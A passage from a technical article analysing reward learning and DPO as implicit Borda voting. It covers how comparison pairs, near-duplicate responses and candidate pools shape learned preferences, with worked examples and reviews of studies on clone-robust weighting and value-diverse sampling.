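The learned ranking also depends on how noisy the raters are. When the three responses are shown equally often, y₁ comes first. But if raters choose as though every reward gap were half as large, y₂ comes first, even though no rater's ranking of the responses has changed.

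Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues divided the respondents by political leaning (45% Republican, 48% Democratic, 7% neither), estimated each group's reward for each answer, and calculated Borda scores.

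With all four answers equally common in the pool, the third answer came first, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward across the population. When the researchers moved a fifth of the pool from some answers to others (a total variation distance of 0.2), a different answer came first.

If the choice model is right, the survey shows that ordinary political disagreement can be large enough for the pool to matter. Respondents each picked one answer, and the researchers inferred all the pairwise preferences from those picks. They chose this question from a larger set, although they report similar results for other Pew questions. The shift of 0.2 is ten times the one in their constructed example. Neither the survey nor the example measures how raters compare chatbot responses.

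### Why DPO inherits the result

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it might seem to avoid the problem. But it relies on the same formula for the ideal policy, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)), and reads it backwards. Any policy π is the ideal policy for the reward

r(y) = (1/β) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + constant.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. For a comparison in which the rater chose y⁺ over y⁻, the loss is

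−log σ((1/β) · {log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]}).

If the policy can take any form, policies correspond one-to-one with sets of scores, up to a constant, so searching over policies reaches the same minimum as searching over scores. Shirali and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited data, the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) under DPO ranks responses by Borda score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, likewise find DPO equivalent to RLHF in their model of the problem. A related method, identity preference optimisation, uses the Borda score directly as its objective.

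The result concerns how much training changes each response's probability, so the response with the highest Borda score need not become the most common. Suppose β is 10, the pool contains A, B and C in equal shares, and the original model produces B five times as often as A. Training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about four, so the trained model still produces B slightly more often.

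The ratios are in the same order as the Borda scores but aren't proportional to them. In the example, A's Borda score is 1.06 times B's, but A's ratio is 1.15 times B's when β is 1 and about four times B's when β is 10. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, overstates the relationship by calling the ratios proportional to the scores.

### When responses face different opponents

The theorem assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, and many methods developers use violate this assumption. Best-of-N methods pair a winner with a loser from the same set of candidates. Active selection chooses the second response based on the first. A project might also compare responses only when they come from the same model.

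The first step of the proof still holds, because each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, now averaged over the opponents it is actually compared with. The second step fails because different responses have different opponents, so a single function f no longer applies to all of them. A response can win often because its opponents are weak, and the fitted scores adjust for this.

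The raters in the next table are the same as in the A, B, C example, and only the pairs they see differ. Each pair in a row is shown equally often, and C's reward is set to 0.

| Pairs shown | A's win rate | B's win rate | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 62.5% | 57.5% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| A–B and A–C | 62.5% | 55% | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| A–C and B–C | 80% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.41 |
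| A–B and B–C | 45% | 57.5% | 0.20 | 0.41 |

In the second row, A wins more of its comparisons than B, but B has the higher reward. B is compared only with A, while half of A's comparisons are against the much weaker C. The shares of the responses shown, half for A and a quarter each for B and C, do not explain this result. If the pairs were drawn independently from a pool with those shares, C's share would be above its 20% threshold and A would lead.

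Adjusting a response's score for the strength of the responses it was compared with works when a single scale of strength underlies the results. Zermelo wanted a method that would do this for chess players who had faced different opponents. Without such a scale, the adjustment depends on which comparisons happen to link the responses.

The choice of pairs can even make the fitted model reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank four responses, from best to worst, as Z, W, X, Y; W, X, Y, Z; and Y, Z, W, X. Everyone prefers W to X. If raters see only the pairs X–Y, Y–Z and Z–W, the first response in each pair wins two-thirds of the time, so the model puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above W, by 0.69 each time. X therefore ends up 2.08 above W, and more ratings of the same pairs would only make this result more certain. With all pairs equally frequent, W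 would rank above X.

Describing reward learning as a Borda vote is therefore accurate for independent pairs and only suggestive for others. The Stanford chapter similarly warns that oversampling some types of response changes the implicit voting rule. Gölz and colleagues also find that with correlated pairs, there is no limit on how much average utility RLHF can lose in the worst case. When a dataset is built from selected pairs, identifying the implicit voting rule requires the whole comparison distribution, not just a list of the candidate responses.

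### Whether the influence of a third response is a fault

Maskin (2024) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that the kind of influence C has on A and B can be useful, because Arrow's condition forces a voting rule to ignore how strongly people feel.

In Maskin's example, 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. The Borda count puts x first. If the 45% move z to last place, y comes first, although nobody has changed their order of x and y. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives condition. But Maskin argues that z's position was informative, because someone who puts z between x and y probably sees a larger difference between x and y than someone who ranks them next to each other.

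The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that an observer has no prior reason to expect any candidate to be valued differently from the others. For any three utilities (high, middle and low), the gap between x and y is high minus low if z lies between them, high minus middle if z is last, and middle minus low if z is first. Exchangeability makes each arrangement of the same three utilities equally likely, so the expected gap is larger when z is in between.

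Of every 100 raters, 45 prefer A to B, and 40 of them rank C between the two. The other 55 prefer B to A, but only 20 of them rank C in between. The Borda count gives a preference two points if C is in between and one point otherwise, so A wins by 85 points to 75. Fewer raters prefer A, but their preferences appear to be stronger.

A reward model can learn this from pairwise comparisons, without any full rankings. A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The 20-percentage-point difference is the share of raters who rank A, C, B minus the share who rank B, C, A.

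Maskin proposes a weaker condition. If two sets of ballots agree, voter by voter, on the order of x and y and on how many candidates lie between them, the collective ranking of x and y must be the same in both. The Borda count meets this condition, and Maskin proves that it is the only continuous rule that does so while also meeting five milder requirements: it must handle any ballots, treat voters alike, treat candidates alike, respond positively when a candidate gains support, and choose the same winner for the whole electorate when separate groups all produce the same strict ranking. Without the last requirement, other rules are possible, and *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies such rules.

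The weaker condition still rules out spoilers, which are candidates who take first-place votes from a similar rival and cause a third candidate to win. C is not a spoiler in this sense because nobody ranks it first.

Some of this defence carries over to language models. Independent samples from one model are exchangeable by construction until someone reads them, so a rater who places one sample between two others sees, on average, a larger gap between those two. But this shows only that the gap is larger, not by how much. Maskin notes that an observer who knows nothing more about the distribution of utilities can draw no other conclusion about intensity from a ranking.

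In reward learning, the pool decides how much the extra strength counts. A rater who prefers A to B adds (1 − c)/2 to A's lead in Borda score if C is first or last, and (1 + c)/2 if C is in between, where c is again C's share of the pool. The rater with C in between therefore counts

(1 + c) / (1 − c)

times as much as the other. The ratio is 1.2 when C makes up 10% of the pool, 2 when it makes up a third, and 9 when it makes up 80%. The raters feel the same in all three cases. A change in the sampling settings could move the ratio from one value to another, and nothing in Maskin's argument favours any of them.

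Adding an intermediate response can also help the response whose supporters prefer it less strongly. In Shirali and colleagues' constructed example, type 1 raters value y₁ five points above y₂, type 2 raters value y₂ six points above y₁, and both types place y₃ in between. Adding y₃ to the pool helps y₁, although it should help y₂ if intermediate options reveal intensity. Type 2 raters value y₁ and y₃ almost equally, so they choose y₁ over y₃ 27% of the time, while type 1 raters choose y₂ over y₃ only 5% of the time. The effect depends on where the intermediate response lies within the gap, which the sampler also determines.

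Maskin's theorem also takes the list of candidates as given, so it cannot be used to decide whether C belonged on the list. Maskin treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. Under this treatment, removing C from the pool moves it from between A and B to last place on 60% of the ballots, so the weaker condition allows the order of A and B to change.

When responses have unequal shares of the pool, the Borda vote violates even the weaker condition. With a fourth response D that every rater ranks last, and a pool of 25% A, 25% B, 40% C and 10% D, A leads B by 5.5 percentage points in Borda score. If the raters who put C between A and B then swap C and D on their ballots, B leads by half a percentage point, although every rater still has A and B in the same order with the same number of responses between them. The lead changes because the response between A and B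 on those ballots now makes up 10% of the pool instead of 40%. Maskin's defence therefore applies in full only when every response has an equal share, and language models produce some answers far more often than others, in many cases as near-duplicates.

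## What near-duplicate responses do to the learned reward

If a language model answers the same question ten times and all ten answers enter the candidate pool, eight may make the same point in slightly different words, leaving only two for everything else. Elections have the same problem when a party nominates several similar candidates, and voting theorists have a test for whether a voting rule handles it.

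### Clones in elections

The test is independence of clones, which Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed as a generalisation of the idea that similar candidates should not split the vote. As before, candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. When one clone drops out and at least one other stays, an outsider who won before must still win, and if a clone won before, one of the remaining clones must win. Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, passes the test in nearly all cases, and Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking rule that makes it pass in the remaining cases.

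*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) illustrates vote splitting with a group choosing where to eat. In the example, 52% of the group prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. Someone then insists on listing the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If each person names only a favourite, the Chinese restaurant's supporters split evenly, with 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

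The Borda count fails in the opposite direction, because a candidate can benefit from having clones. Suppose the Indian restaurant is the one with two floors, and everyone prefers the ground floor to the basement. For every 100 people, the ground floor gets 48 points against the Chinese restaurant and 100 against the basement, for a total of 148. The Chinese restaurant gets 52 against each floor, for a total of 104, so it loses.

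That result depends on everyone ranking the copy below the original. Raters usually don't agree on which of two paraphrases of one answer is better. If people pick between the floors at random, the ground floor gets only 50 points against the basement, and the Chinese restaurant wins by 104 to 98. Listing more floors would not help the Indian restaurant either, because each extra floor adds 50 points to the ground floor's total and 52 to the Chinese restaurant's. Copies that raters choose between at random can change the order of two responses only if the pool also contains a third kind of response.

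### Three more copies of B

In the earlier example with three kinds of response, B beats A by 55% to 45% and C by 60% to 40%, while A beats C by 80% to 20%. The table gives the Borda scores of A and B in four pools, with comparisons between copies counted as ties.

| Pool | C's share | A's Borda score | B's Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 33% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Three extra copies of B | 17% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
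| Three extra copies of A | 17% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| One extra copy of C | 50% | 63.8% | 56.3% |

Three extra copies of B put B ahead of A, although both scores fall. B's score falls because more of its opponents are copies that it only ties with. A's score falls further because C, the opponent that A beats most often, now makes up a sixth of the pool instead of a third. Adding three copies of A instead reduces C's share just as much, so A loses its lead to B in that case too.

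If β is 10 and the original model produces A and B equally often, three extra copies of B change the ratio of A to B in the trained policy's output from about 4:1 to about 1:1.4.

In general, suppose a pool has m equally common responses and k copies of some response z join it. A's lead over B in Borda score becomes

[m · (old lead) + k · (P(A ≻ z) − P(B ≻ z))] / (m + k).

As k grows, the first term matters less. When almost the whole pool is one answer in different words, how often a response beats that answer determines its rank.

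In this example, the copies of B put the Condorcet winner first, which many people would call an improvement. An extra copy of C would instead have widened A's lead, even though the raters' opinions are the same in both cases. If a single Bradley–Terry model had generated the labels, copies could not have changed the order.

### Why chatbot answers come in clusters

Conitzer and colleagues observe that two chatbot responses may often be very similar, whereas restaurants are rarely clones of each other. They therefore consider independence of clones important for reward learning, and note that the Borda count violates it badly.

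Halpern and colleagues attribute the clusters to the way language models produce answers. A model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer to a given prompt, and sampling produces many versions of each, with the explanation reordered or the wording more or less verbose. The number of versions that reach the raters depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people prefer. Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models get better at fluent paraphrase. How often it occurs in practice depends on the decoding settings and the models that supply the responses, and has to be measured.

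Duplication can also be deliberate. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives adversarial manipulation as one reason to want a method that resists duplication. In the example above, someone who wanted A to lose could simply add three paraphrases of A, without submitting bad answers or bribing raters.

### When raters choose from longer lists

When raters compare two responses at a time, a copy of a response takes votes from the original only if the two are compared with each other. When raters pick one favourite from three or more responses, the copy and the original can split votes if they are shown together. Xu and colleagues showed that Luce's condition, under which the relative odds of choosing two responses don't depend on the other options, is unreasonable for synonyms. They found that when raters choose from three or more responses, duplicates can reverse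 the learned reward's ranking.

In one example, 60% of raters like only the first of two kinds of response, and 40% like only the second. Raters are indifferent between responses of the kind they like. If a list contains two responses of the first kind and one of the second, the first two get 30% of the picks each and the third gets 40%. The best fit under Luce's formula for choices from a menu then gives the third response a reward log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher than each of the others.

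Among lists that contain both kinds of response, the popular kind gets the higher reward only if its share of the picks is greater than its average share of the options. In mixed pairs, each kind is half of the options, so any majority of the picks is enough. In longer lists, the popular kind's share of the options can exceed its share of the picks. If the starting model produces the popular kind 80% of the time, as in Xu and colleagues' simulation, that kind makes up 66% of the responses in mixed lists of four on average but gets only 60% of the picks. In the simulation, training on pairs led to a policy that consistently produced the popular kind, while training on larger lists led to one that consistently produced the other. This failure is more likely when the starting model already produces mostly the popular kind.

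Xu and colleagues also tested this with real text and a neural reward model. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tends to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of list length. After training on pairs, the reward model matched the simulated raters' choices on about 70% of test pairs. After training on lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it matched them on fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The reason is the same as before, since GPT-4 answers made up 75% of the options in these lists but only about 70% of the picks.

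Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice from a list into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust. The obvious method, recording that the chosen response beat each of the others, does not solve the problem, because in the list with picks of 30%, 30% and 40%, the unpopular response would beat each popular one by 40 to 30. Asking each rater to rank the whole list would work, because 60% of raters would place both popular responses above the unpopular one.

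Near-duplicates also split the vote in best-of-N pairs when judges with different tastes pick the winners, even though the reward model trains only on pairs. When a single consistent judge picks the winners, the pairs preserve the correct order.

Near-duplicate responses can skew some training methods even with ordinary pairwise data. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reproduce the spread of preferences in a population, treats the log of a response's probability under the policy as its reward. Suppose there are ten ways to phrase the popular answer and a hundred ways to phrase the other. To match a 60–40 preference, the method makes each popular phrasing 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one, so the popular answer gets only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them,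 and prove a similar failure for sequence likelihood calibration, another method that trains the policy directly on comparisons.

### Robustness to approximate clones

Tideman's definition assumes full rankings and a single winner, so Procaccia and colleagues write a new one for reward learning. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. They assume that each rater chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, and that the difference between a rater's rewards for two responses is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

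A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing response's reward by more than δ. The definition assumes that every observed win share equals the true one. With fewer comparisons, an added copy brings more information, so the rewards might reasonably change.

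This requirement is stricter than Tideman's because it covers every response's reward, not only the winner's. The extra strictness makes sense because policy training uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

A developer can easily merge exact duplicates before training. But merging all responses closer than some cut-off does not meet the definition, because adding a third response between two that were just far enough apart to count separately could cause all three to be merged.

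The assumption about rewards rules out the restaurant case, where everybody prefers the ground floor, because a Bradley–Terry rater who compares two responses with nearly equal rewards picks each about half the time. Real raters may not behave like this. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, most people might pick the clean one even though they hardly care about the difference. The clean answer would then gain wins against its near-copy, as in an election.

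### Why the usual fit is not robust

The standard method in Procaccia and colleagues' analysis is regularised maximum likelihood, which adds a penalty of (λ/2) · Σ r(y)² to the Bradley–Terry loss. To show that it is not robust, they construct a population of three types, with these rewards:

| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| b | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
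| c | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Here a beats b by 64% to 36%, b beats c by the same margin, and c beats a by 55% to 45%, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda scores are 53% for a, 50% for b and 47% for c. Adding an exact copy of c changes the scores to 51% for a, 53% for b and 48% for each copy of c, so b replaces a in first place. The copy helps b because b beats c far more often than a does.

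Since the fitted rewards follow the Borda scores, the rewards of a and b must swap order, so at least one of them must change by some positive amount. For any δ smaller than that amount, no choice of ε works, because the copy is at distance zero from c.

The main problem is that a near-duplicate counts as a full response, whether it differs from the original by a paragraph or a comma. If m responses are equally common, adding a near-duplicate of one raises that response's share, counting both versions, from 1/m to 2/(m + 1).

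### Weighting responses by how much space they represent

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. First choose a reference space S, which should stand for all possible responses, and pick a point in it at random. The weight w(y) of a response is the probability that y is the nearest pool response to that point. The loss becomes

−Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)².

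In their illustration, S is a square with sides of length 1, and the pool has responses at three of its corners. A fourth response then appears close to the corner (1, 1).

| Position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new response takes most of the pair's weight because it lies between the original and the rest of the square. This uneven split hardly affects the other two responses, which do about equally well against either member of the pair. The pair's combined weight does affect them, and it rises from 0.375 to 0.420. This increase shrinks to zero as the new response moves closer to the original. Without weighting, the pair's share would rise from a third to a half regardless of the distance between them.

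The main theorem is that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones. Procaccia and colleagues prove it through the curvature of the loss, but there is a shorter route through the equation that each response satisfies at the minimum:

Σ_z w(z) · P(y ≻ z) = λ · r(y) + Σ_z w(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is a Borda score with weighted opponents, and the weighted method ranks responses by it. When a very close copy joins the pool, these scores change only slightly, and so do the weights if the copy's weight is added to the original's. Consider the response whose reward rises most. Its reward has risen at least as much as every other response's, so its predicted chance of beating each of them has not fallen. The λ · r(y) term can therefore rise only by about as much as the scores and weights have changed. The same reasoning limits the largest fall. The limit on how far any reward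 can move is inversely proportional to λ, so it is looser when the penalty is weak.

A stable reward can still be far from what raters want on average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover the population's average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Suppose everyone in one population values response b 0.69 points above response a. In another, half the raters value b 6.9 points above a and the other half value it 0.69 points below. Both populations choose b two-thirds of the time, but the average gap is 0.69 in the first and 3.1 in the second. Weighting does not help, because the two populations give identical data.

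### "Describe Paris"

Procaccia and colleagues ran a case study with one prompt, "Describe Paris", to test whether clones affect neural reward models. GPT-4o-mini wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and it also simulated three types of raters.

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really likes | mildly interested | very uninterested |
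| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really likes |
| Food | very uninterested | really likes | mildly interested |

These are the preferences from the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. For the first dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random for each comparison, generated a description for each topic, and asked a randomly chosen type of rater to pick one. For the second, they added "restaurants" as a topic that nearly duplicates food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and each description appeared in only one comparison.

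The researchers then trained a small neural network to learn a reward from the text embeddings and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second, consistent with the proof. With the weighted loss, the three topics had about the same average reward in both datasets.

The study shows that the effect can occur in a network that generalises between descriptions it has seen only once, without a separate score for every response or many comparisons of the same pair. But it is weak evidence about how much clones matter in ordinary training. The researchers chose a population in which they already knew that copying would change the winner, and the extra topic raised the share of descriptions about food or restaurants from a third to a half. "Restaurants" is also a looser copy of "food" than a paraphrase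 would be. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that a plain request to describe Paris might not produce such distinct categories, and that the study does not show how common clones are. Halpern and colleagues' June 2026 survey presents the theorem but cites no test of the weighting on human comparisons.

### Choosing the geometry instead of the pool

The weights depend on a distance measure and a reference space, both of which someone has to choose. Halpern and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden from detecting duplicates to specifying when responses count as close.

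Text embeddings may not measure closeness in the way that matters to raters. "The president is Jacob Zuma" and "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" are nearly the same sentence, but only one was correct in the PRISM example. If an embedding puts them close together, they share the weight of a single region. They can still get different rewards, since each keeps its own win probabilities, but each counts for less as an opponent. Conversely, a long answer and a short one may give the same advice but be far apart in the embedding, and then both keep a large weight.

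The choice of reference space can also change which response comes first, even when the raters, the responses and the distances between them stay the same. Suppose A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the reference space runs from 0 to 1, C is the nearest response for a quarter of it, so C's weight is 25%. That is above the 20% needed for A to come first. If the space runs from −0.5 to 1, C's weight falls to a sixth, which is below 20%, so B comes first.

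In the Paris study, Procaccia and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 1,500 dimensions and used a unit cube in that space as the reference space. A random point in the cube is about 22 units from the origin, whereas OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so almost every reference point is far from any actual text. The weights therefore mainly reflect which descriptions lie in the direction of the cube, although close copies still share weight. The researchers recognise that the cube may contain many points that are not reasonable answers. They repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed descriptions, and romance again came first both with and without the clones.

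Procaccia and colleagues interpret the weighted loss as an approximation to the loss they would get if the pool contained every response in S, with the nearest available response substituted for each missing one. Under this interpretation, the method is still a Borda vote, but it uses a uniform distribution over S instead of the sampler's distribution. The advantage is that repeatedly sampling the same answer cannot change the uniform distribution. This does not establish that equal volumes of embedding space should have equal influence, and a strange answer alone in a large region would count for more than a sensible one with many neighbours.

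*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) constructs other weightings for points in Euclidean space that satisfy symmetry, continuity and resistance to clones. The paper also covers problems such as combining many similar tasks into one benchmark score, but it still takes the distances as given. A developer could instead change the voting rule. Maximal lotteries, for example, are unaffected by exact copies and don't need a distance to handle them, but near-duplicates can still change the result.

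## The view that a pool limits which preferences can be learned

A different weighting or voting rule can correct for answers that appear too often in the pool, but not for answers that never appear. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model that writes the candidates produces only secular replies, religious raters have to choose among those, and their choices won't show that they wanted a faith-based one.

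This limit applies no matter how the raters' choices are used. A Borda vote, a majority vote and a separate reward model for each user all rely on the recorded choices, which contain no information about who wants religious comfort. On this view, which answers are missing from the pool matters more than how often each answer appears in it.

### Absent answers and rare ones

If raters never compare religious replies with secular ones, any difference in how the reward model scores the two kinds comes from how the network generalises, and collecting more comparisons between secular replies will not fix this. The same happened when raters never compared GPT-4's answers with Flan-T5's.

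A kind of reply is rarely absent from the pool altogether, though, because a language model gives almost every reply some probability. Nucleus sampling can cut the rarest ones to zero. If religious replies make up a share q of the pool and pairs are independent, a fraction 2q(1 − q) of the pairs contain one religious and one non-religious reply. That is about 770 pairs in 10,000 when q is 4%, but only about 20 when q is 0.1%.

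With unlimited comparisons, raters' preferences between the two kinds would become clear in either case, so a rare reply only reduces precision. But the loss is severe when learning what individual users prefer. The median participant in PRISM made 19 comparisons, and with q at 4% would see one or two mixed pairs.

### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues surveyed people to find out whether they want different things from a chatbot even in everyday use. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy).

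The survey had 60 prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Each came with four short replies, all written by the language model Llama-3.3-70B. One was the model's default reply. The researchers picked the other three from replies the model had written to reflect different values. Two of these reflected opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced between them. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's, and for the rest it was gender roles or individualism. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples meant to be nationally representative. Each person saw 20 prompts and picked a favourite reply to each.

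A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores on it. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked much alike because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the World Values Survey asks about topics such as God and abortion.

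These averages leave out every choice of the default reply, which people chose 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers reasonably excluded it because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it would have given one end of the scale two candidates. When they included those choices, people leaned towards self-expression, although many still fell on the survival side, and the traditional–secular scores stayed balanced.

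But an American saw only about 14 prompts on the two dimensions combined, and the exclusion leaves just five or six of those choices. Someone who picked at random among the three curated replies to three prompts would have a 37% chance of scoring on the traditional side and the same chance of scoring on the secular side, so part of the spread is noise. The popularity of the default reply also suggests that a model's usual answer is often good enough for most people, even if it fails a minority.

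### What 21 models answered

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and sampled 20 replies to each prompt at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was more secular, or more self-expressive, than the balanced reply from the survey. It was right 80% to 91% of the time on the hand-labelled survey replies, depending on the language and the dimension.

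In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. This tendency in the models was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The evidence for the lean is convincing, but the 41% depends on how the judge scores replies. It records a tie only when it gives exactly equal probabilities with the two replies in either order, so a reply slightly more secular than the balanced one usually scores 1, the same as an emphatically secular one. A person who always picks the balanced reply scores 0.5, and could count as unmatched even by models whose replies differ only slightly from the balanced one.

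Raters usually see at most four replies, so the more relevant measure for preference data is how often a small set of candidates includes a reply expressing a given value. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional reply, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If every draw had the same chance of producing such a reply, those figures would correspond to about 4% and 9% of individual replies.

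The range of values did not steadily widen as the temperature rose. The researchers also tested a temperature of zero and one in between (0.5 in the main text, 0.1 in the appendix). The replies to the procrastination prompt suggest why raising the temperature did not reliably help. GPT-4o's four samples at temperature 1 all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. The wording varied, but none suggested that the user get back to work.

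### Asking for four different replies at once

When replies are sampled independently, the earlier ones don't affect the later ones. If the first three are secular, the fourth is just as likely to be secular as it would have been otherwise. Negatively correlated sampling makes a kind of reply less likely once the set contains one like it. Zhang and colleagues do this by prompting one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes all four in one pass, so each can depend on the ones before it.

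With the new prompt, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt names neither value. At the rates above, independent sampling would need about 23 draws to reach 60% for traditional replies and nine to reach 53% for survival-oriented ones. One of GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user under the new prompt offered to talk through the task, and another suggested working on it for just five minutes.

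Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found a similar advantage in a more general test. The model produced more varied replies, at comparable quality, when it wrote several in one pass or one after another with the earlier ones in view than when it sampled each independently.

### Training on PRISM prompts

To test whether the missing replies affect training, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM, which they describe as the most diverse open preference dataset before theirs. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), it records the judgements of 1,500 people in 75 countries, who wrote their own opening prompts and rated replies from up to four models. The researchers used only these opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, with three pools of candidates:

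- independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 1
- PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, also at temperature 1
- negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B

PRISM's 21 models are not the 21 in the survey. They are older and include Flan-T5-XXL.

The human ratings played no part in training. A version of the GPT-4o judge that could declare ties more easily chose the reply in each set that best expressed a given value, and the researchers repeated the experiment for each of the four values. They tried four ways of training or steering a model:

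- prompt steering, which puts ten examples of chosen replies in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies
- DPO, applied after fine-tuning
- group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also applied after fine-tuning, a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average

The same judge then compared the resulting model's replies with the original model's. The table shows how often the smaller of two Llama models won after DPO.

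| Value to learn | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Negatively correlated sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, where it reached 43% and the 21-model pool reached 49%. Zhang and colleagues summarise the win rates after fine-tuning as around 70% to 90%, which slightly overstates the results for secular-rational values, where they ranged from 55% to 70%. The original models already leaned towards those values, so they had less room to shift. The 21-model pool also had some effect, producing win rates of 60% to 65% for survival values after fine-tuning.

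The standard errors suggest that the win rate near 50% after DPO on independent samples from one model comes mostly from ties, rather than a mix of wins and losses. If each rate is an average over the 608 test prompts, with a tie counting as half a win, the judge saw no difference in traditional values between the trained and original models on about 94% of prompts. Under the same assumptions, the model trained on negatively correlated samples was more traditional than the original on about 63% of prompts, tied on about 37%, and almost never less traditional.

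### Why one model beat 21

Adding models to a pool helps only if they differ in the relevant way. If each of 21 models gives a traditional reply 4% of the time, then 4% of the combined pool's replies will be traditional too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

PRISM's candidates differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer, according to *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). On abortion, for instance, one reply might give information while the other declined to discuss it. Movva and colleagues found these differences by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between the text embeddings of two replies into a few components that people can interpret. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues later built with negatively correlated sampling,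 the replies differed more in topics and values.

The DPO results are the best evidence that this variation matters for reward learning, because DPO infers a reward from stored comparisons. In GRPO, the judge supplies the reward directly by comparing each new reply with one from the dataset. The researchers also often used a stronger KL penalty for GRPO models trained on independent samples, in one case eight times as strong, because these models tended to collapse into refusals or into answering "no" to almost everything. A stronger penalty limits how far the win rate can rise.

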